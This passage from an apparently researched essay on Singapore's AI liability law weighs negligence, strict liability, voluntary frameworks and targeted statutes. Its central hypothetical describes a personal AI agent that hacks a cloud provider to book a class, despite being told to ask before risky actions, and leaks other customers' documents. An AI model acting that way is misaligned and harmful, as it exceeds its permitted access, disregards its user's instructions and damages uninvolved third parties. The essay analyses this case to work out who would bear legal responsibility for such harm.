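| Cloud provider Z | Its own security, but little about the agent | Perhaps add barriers against agents |
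| Z's other customers | Where they kept their documents | Very little |

This emphasis on control resembles Soh's account of car crashes, but nothing in the paper shows that he supplied it.

### Where negligence runs into difficulty

A claim by Z or its customers could fail at several stages, starting with the duty of care. The group generally agreed that carelessness by the parties behind the agent could foreseeably harm these victims. But Singapore law also requires a sufficiently close relationship between the two sides, and Company Y had no particular connection with Z. If Y owed Z a duty, it might owe one to the whole world. Some members argued that control could create the required relationship, since a company that decides how and where an agent operates should have its potential victims in mind. Soh used the infected potatoes case to make a similar point about control.

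If there was a duty, a court would have to decide how many safeguards were enough. For Alice, the group suggested the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". She had told the agent to ask before taking risky actions, and such a person probably wouldn't have done more. If she had to watch it constantly, she would have little use for an assistant. The companies' position is less clear. They might point to their warnings, but a warning that an agent may do something unexpected is too vague to help anyone avoid a particular danger. If courts accepted such warnings too readily, each company could pass the risk along until it reached the user.

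Causation is difficult to establish because the hack might have resulted from the model's training, Y's design, Alice's instructions or a combination of them. The agent's written reasoning seems to help Alice, since it suggests that the agent would have ignored better instructions too. The group was wary of relying on it because such text does not always accurately describe how a model reached its decision.

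The final obstacle is that negligence law compensates only for foreseeable types of harm. It does not usually matter whether the defendant could foresee how the harm would happen. For example, a company that deploys a trading agent can foresee financial losses from bad trades, so it might still be liable if the agent caused them by stealing from other users' accounts. The harm from an agent hacking a cloud provider to book a class is much harder to foresee. Some members replied that everyone knows agents are unpredictable, so everyone involved has accepted that risk. Soh made a similar argument about cars, where it is more convincing because the likely injury is obvious. In Alice's case, the group thought foreseeability would probably remain a problem unless someone could define the type of harm more narrowly.

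It is also possible that everyone in the story took reasonable care, in which case a negligence claim would fail even if the victims had perfect evidence. Soh's account offers no solution to this within negligence law, because having control over a risk does not by itself make someone careless.

### What strict liability would fix or worsen

Under strict liability, Z and its customers could recover without proving carelessness. The group discussed making the model developer, the system provider and the deployer (the organisation using the agent) jointly responsible, so that a victim could claim against any of them. The companies would divide the cost, partly according to how much control each had. The law might instead name one company to pay first, as the roundtable proposed for fleet operators. Choosing that company is easier for taxis, which have an obvious operator, than for an agent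 assembled from several companies' products.

Members who favoured strict liability thought it would compensate victims more effectively and push companies to limit what their agents can do. Others worried that companies would face open-ended claims, because an agent's mistake can spread much further than a faulty appliance's. Users might become careless if they never had to pay. A company would also be liable whether or not it had tested its agent thoroughly, which might weaken the incentive to test. Some answered that even a careful company chose to release something it knew to be unpredictable. The incentive argument seems overstated, since a company that prevents accidents has fewer to pay for.

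The group considered narrower versions of strict liability. It might apply only to high-risk uses or to services sold to consumers, or the law might cap the amount. It might also cover only people within a step or two of the agent, which could compensate Z but not the customers whose data leaked. Some members saw a parallel in *Rylands v Fletcher*, the English case that made a landowner strictly liable when water burst from a reservoir and flooded a neighbouring mine. Others hesitated to class agents with dangerous things. The group also cautioned against enacting product liability laws for AI without further study. The European Union has already expanded its product liability rules to cover defective AI systems placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

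### The majority view and what remains open

Most of the group thought that the common law, which judges develop case by case, could handle many cases involving agents with some adaptation. They pointed to the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*. B2C2, a trading firm, had gained from cryptocurrency trades that its program made at about 250 times the market rate after a technical failure. Quoine, the exchange operator whose own lapse had caused the failure, argued that the trades should be reversed as a mistake. The court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when writing the program, found no knowledge of any mistake, and upheld the trades. The case shows that judges can examine what the people behind software knew. But it supports the majority less than it first appears to, because B2C2's program followed fixed rules, whereas an agent may take steps that no programmer considered.

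Even those who trusted the common law accepted that victims would find it slow and expensive to prove their claims. Some members thought judges could manage this gradually, as they have with other complex evidence. Others thought it might be nearly impossible to find what had gone wrong inside a trained model.

The group left three questions for further study. One is how to divide responsibilities among the companies involved. Model developers can shape an agent's basic behaviour but do not know how customers will use it, while deployers know how it will be used but have less power to change the model. Control may shift towards model developers for the most advanced agents, and IMDA wants to examine that possibility separately.

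Another question is how to help consumers and others with little bargaining power. Suggestions include cheaper and faster ways to settle disputes, rules requiring companies to keep records, and presumptions that would make claims easier to prove. SAL's roundtable saw little need for such presumptions because the fleet operator would pay first. Alice's victims would have no such operator to claim against unless one were designated by law.

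The hardest question is who should bear a loss that nobody could have foreseen when everyone took proper precautions. The group listed factors that might matter, including how clearly companies had described the agent's limits, who profited from it and whether anyone had insurance, but did not decide how much weight each should carry.

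## Does Soh think voluntary frameworks need legislation behind them?

Soh does not appear to have answered this question directly in print. He has described the frameworks in a co-authored book chapter and has warned that some laws about AI could protect companies at their victims' expense. His work on liability suggests that Singapore could manage without a general AI statute but may need legislation to compensate some victims, though he has not stated this position himself.

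### What Soh has said

The chapter is "Artificial Intelligence in the Regulatory Wonderland", by Soh, Larissa Koh and Yeong, the chief executive of SAL. Singapore Management University still listed it as forthcoming in May 2026. Allen and colleagues quoted what is very probably a draft of it in January 2025, though they name one co-author differently. In the draft, Soh and his co-authors call the Model Framework "voluntary" and "ready-to-use". They describe a "collaborative style of governance" in which industry and government develop measures together over several rounds. They write that this helps regulators understand the technology and "therefore what could eventually become" rules and regulations for it.

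That makes the framework a possible step towards regulation, but the authors say only that rules could follow, not that they should. It is also impossible to separate Soh's view from that of Yeong, who has publicly defended the present arrangements.

In July 2022 Soh sat on a panel called "Operationalising AI Governance in Organisations: Why, What and How?" at a privacy conference in Singapore. The university's list of his talks does not include a summary of what he said.

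He said more about legislation in *The executive's guide to getting AI wrong* (2022), an article for a management magazine that Singapore Management University publishes. He explains there why he distrusts some laws, but does not mention Singapore's frameworks.

His example is an American lawsuit against McDonald's. Stella Liebeck, aged 79, suffered third-degree burns from coffee served at 88°C. She asked the company to pay her medical bills of around US$20,000, and it offered US$800. Evidence at the trial showed that McDonald's had received about 700 reports of burns over the previous decade. The jury awarded her US$2.7 million in punitive damages, though she eventually settled for less than US$500,000. Soh says companies portrayed the case as one of greed and frivolous litigation, then used it to lobby for limits on the damages injured people could recover.

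Soh thinks AI companies can similarly benefit from exaggerating how independent their systems are. If the public believes that a system makes its own decisions, lawmakers may pass laws to deal with imaginary problems, which would help the companies by "shielding them from liability for any dangerous products they serve". He admits to some exaggeration too. When he sold AI to legal organisations, he compared his systems to babies who knew little beyond the data his company gave them, because he knew this would help sales.

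The article predates ChatGPT, and its repeated claim that AI is mostly "just math" is now a poor guide to what these systems can do. Its warning about lobbying doesn't depend on that claim. The warning arguably applies to voluntary guidance too, although Soh does not make the connection, because companies help to develop Singapore's frameworks and Parliament does not have to debate them.

The implications of his liability work are less clear. His reliance on negligence suggests he thinks responsibility can be established without a general AI act. But he also wants some regulation, and no-fault compensation, which he is open to, would probably need a statute.

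Parliament could legislate to punish companies that ignore the frameworks or to change who pays when someone is hurt. Soh's work is mostly about the latter.

### How guidance can gain legal force without an AI statute

A voluntary framework can still affect a lawsuit, but its limits are clearest for the cloud customers in IMDA's hypothetical case, whose documents leaked when Alice's agent hacked their provider. They have no contract with the company that built the agent, and they cannot easily find out what went wrong inside the agent.

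Their lawyer might use the frameworks as evidence in a negligence claim, because a court has to decide what a reasonable company would have done and published guidance can help it decide. If the company had offered none of the human approval points that IMDA's framework for agents recommends, the lawyer could argue that it fell short of accepted practice. IMDA leans this way in its discussion paper. Where it lists what each party might reasonably have done, it refers readers to technical guidance on agents, including some from Australian and Singaporean cybersecurity agencies. Courts would have plenty of guidance to draw on. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for legal practitioners, also mentions guidance on testing generative AI for five common risks, including data leakage and made-up answers.

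This could help to supply the standard of care missing from Soh's account, although he does not suggest it himself.

However, guidance is only evidence, and a court may decide that reasonable care required something else. Every part of the Model Framework is optional, so leaving one out is not obviously careless, and AI Verify has no pass mark. The cloud customers would also still face the difficulties with duty of care and causation. They might even lose because of the guidance, since a company that followed every recommendation would have good evidence that it took care.

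Parliament could strengthen the guidance without making it compulsory. Singapore's Road Traffic Act already does this for the Highway Code. Breaking the code is not in itself a crime, but either side in a lawsuit can cite a breach to help show who was liable. A similar clause for AI would clarify the frameworks' status in court, though victims would still need evidence of a breach.

Contracts can make guidance binding on the companies that sign them. A hospital buying a diagnostic system might require the supplier to test it with AI Verify and follow the Model Framework. If the supplier broke that promise, the hospital could sue without proving carelessness. Lim How Khang, who teaches law and computer science at SMU, argues in the August 2026 article *Assurance as Infrastructure* that procurement, insurance and companies' checks on their suppliers could turn voluntary guidance into de facto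 requirements. Lim adds that the government may speed this up by using its own testing tools in the public sector.

Contracts also let companies plan for mistakes. In one of IMDA's examples, a company's agent buys goods and staff review the purchases once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week. But under a rule called privity, generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so the cloud customers could not rely on promises that other companies made to each other. A Singapore statute allows the parties to give outsiders enforceable rights, but companies have little reason to do so. Even when a customer has a contract, the supplier may have disclaimed responsibility. The Unfair Contract Terms Act limits some disclaimers, and IMDA's group wanted further study of how far disclaimers should go.

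In some industries, guidance carries more weight because a regulator expects companies to follow it. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, published principles for the use of AI in finance in 2018 and, according to Allen and colleagues, updated them in 2019 to reflect the Model Framework. In November 2025 it consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk. Banks have good reason to take such guidelines seriously even where they are not law, because they need to stay on good terms with MAS.

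The rules for medical software are firmer. The Health Sciences Authority sets specific requirements for AI devices that companies submit for registration, as Yeong explained in The Straits Times' *Singapore's twin engine approach to AI regulation* (2024). Lim describes a newer arrangement that lets selected public healthcare institutions develop AI software without the usual licensing and registration. In return, they must have safeguards such as oversight by clinicians and notify the regulator before using the software.

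This approach works only if some regulator oversees the activity, and a personal assistant that books classes and browses the web doesn't clearly belong to any industry. Lim concedes that a failure in an underlying model, or an AI-enabled attack from abroad, may involve no identifiable deployer in Singapore and no clear regulator. Even if a regulator did fine the company that built the agent, the fine would not compensate the cloud customers, who would still have to bring their own negligence claim and face the same problems of proof.

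### The narrow laws Singapore has passed

Parliament has passed binding laws that deal with AI, but each covers a particular harm. The Legal 500, a legal directory, traces the first express mention of "artificial intelligence" in Singapore law to an elections bill introduced in September 2024. The main recent statutes are these:

- The Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act 2024 bans online election advertising that contains digitally generated or manipulated content about candidates. It came into force in January 2025. It gives generative AI as one example of how someone might produce such content, so the ban does not depend on the use of AI.
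- The Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2025 helps the authorities act against people who use generative AI to make entirely synthetic images of a person. It also covers AI-generated child abuse material, whether or not a real child was involved.
- The Protection from Scams Act 2025 lets the police order banks to restrict a person's banking temporarily if there is reason to believe that the person may send money to a scammer. It applies with or without AI.
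- The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 creates a commission that can order the removal of harmful online material, including some deepfakes. It also allows victims to sue the people responsible and, in some circumstances, online platforms.

Other laws make AI easier to develop. Yeong points out that the Copyright Act 2021 allows developers to train models on copyrighted works if they have lawful access to them. Changes to data protection law let companies reuse personal data for research and business improvement, although they must first try to build their models with anonymised data.

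Lim says the election ban took about five weeks to pass. This supports the argument that Singapore can wait for a specific problem and then legislate quickly. But waiting works best for harms the public notices. Lim accepts that the system moves fastest on scams, impersonation and election deepfakes. A business that loses money because of another company's agent is less likely to prompt an urgent bill.

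The online safety law is the most relevant to Soh's work because it gives victims someone to sue. Parliament evidently can create a new civil claim for one type of harm without regulating AI in general. But this claim is for online abuse, so it would not help a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot.

A general AI act might not help the pedestrian either. The European Union's AI Act regulates systems by the risks they pose, while separate product liability rules cover compensation for defective AI. Singapore's product liability rules apply only in narrow circumstances, such as when consumer goods fail to meet specified safety standards, and IMDA's discussion group noted that they do not cover losses from AI. Extending those rules would help injured people more than making the Model Framework compulsory.

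Among Singapore's neighbours, Vietnam has passed Southeast Asia's first comprehensive AI statute and Thailand has a draft bill, while the region's shared guides remain voluntary. Han-Wei Liu of SMU compares national approaches across the region in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (2026).

### The debate over a general AI law

In his 2024 commentary, Yeong defends the present mix of existing law, targeted updates, guidance and testing. He thinks Singapore should put equal emphasis on helping companies adopt AI and protecting consumers. Like the officials, he points out that existing laws, such as the one on misinformation, often cover AI. He also thinks testing helps prepare for regulation, because regulators need an objective way to measure whether a company has met a standard. He is open to new laws if they prove necessary.

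Yeong acknowledges that this approach assumes AI is merely a tool. That assumption is harder to accept for agents that choose many of their own steps. Soh would probably still accept most of it, since he attributes what AI systems do to the people who build and use them.

Lim also thinks Singapore can do without a general act, but he puts more weight on enforcement. He thinks such an act is less necessary if companies can prove their systems are safe and regulators enforce existing laws. He cites penalties totalling S$1 million over the data breach at SingHealth, a public healthcare group, and S$27.45 million that MAS imposed on nine financial institutions in July 2025. The authorities have also issued directives to Meta, Apple and Google under the Online Criminal Harms Act, the first over impersonation scams. Lim does not present any of these as cases of AI going wrong, so they are better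 evidence that Singapore's regulators will act than that existing laws suit AI.

Lim's argument from Singapore's size is stronger. Singapore is too small for its laws to change how foreign companies build their most advanced models, but it can require organisations in Singapore to show that the systems they use are safe. He admits that this will be worth little unless other countries recognise Singapore's tests.

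Manoj Harjani, a policy researcher, is less confident. In *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), he writes that it is unclear whether existing law and voluntary guidelines are sufficient. He thinks the discussion has concentrated on unintended harms such as bias and paid too little attention to deliberate attacks, such as those on self-driving cars or face-recognition locks. He also worries about lost jobs and about pressure from the United States and China, which a domestic AI act could do little to relieve. He does not call for such an act, but suggests extending some existing cybersecurity rules to AI. His point about attacks is a good argument for compulsory security standards, because liability for negligence applies only after an attack has hurt someone.

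Jason Grant Allen, lead author on the study that quotes Soh's chapter, replied to Harjani later that year in *A Difficult Act to Maintain*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He argues that light regulation is a political and economic choice, not a neutral position, and that it attracts investment and leaves technology companies to build most of the infrastructure. He also disputes that innovation needs protection from government, since decades of public investment helped create the AI industry. He suggests that Singapore may need firmer rules in particular sectors as companies deploy AI on an industrial scale, but does not say which sectors or what the rules should be. Sector rules would strengthen regulators such as MAS, but general-purpose agents could still be left without a clear regulator.

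Soh is closest to Yeong and Lim in relying mainly on existing law. He shares some of Allen's suspicion about whose interests the rules serve, but his published work neither supports nor opposes Allen's proposal. The other four mostly discuss how to prevent harm and keep public trust, while Soh mainly asks who should pay once harm has happened.

### The government's position in late 2026

The government's statements in the second half of 2026 did not promise a general AI law. In July the law minister, Edwin Tong, said that Singapore no longer drafts laws only for today's technologies, according to CNA's *Singapore laws must keep pace with technologies yet to be invented* (2026). His examples were rules on fake news and cybercrime, which suggests he meant broadly worded laws about particular harms. In August Lim wrote that Singapore had no immediate plans for a general AI law.

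Ministers raised the possibility of firmer safeguards in the autumn but said less about liability. In September, Murali Pillai, a politician who has served as a minister of state for law, published an opinion article, *The defining frontier of law today is human striving* (2026), under the line "Who answers for wrong and harm is not a question for machines". Soh would agree, but the line doesn't specify which people should answer.

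The government will have to be more specific in the autonomous vehicle bill it plans for 2027. Even if that bill doesn't require victims of driverless taxis to prove fault, people harmed by other AI systems would still have to rely mainly on negligence law.
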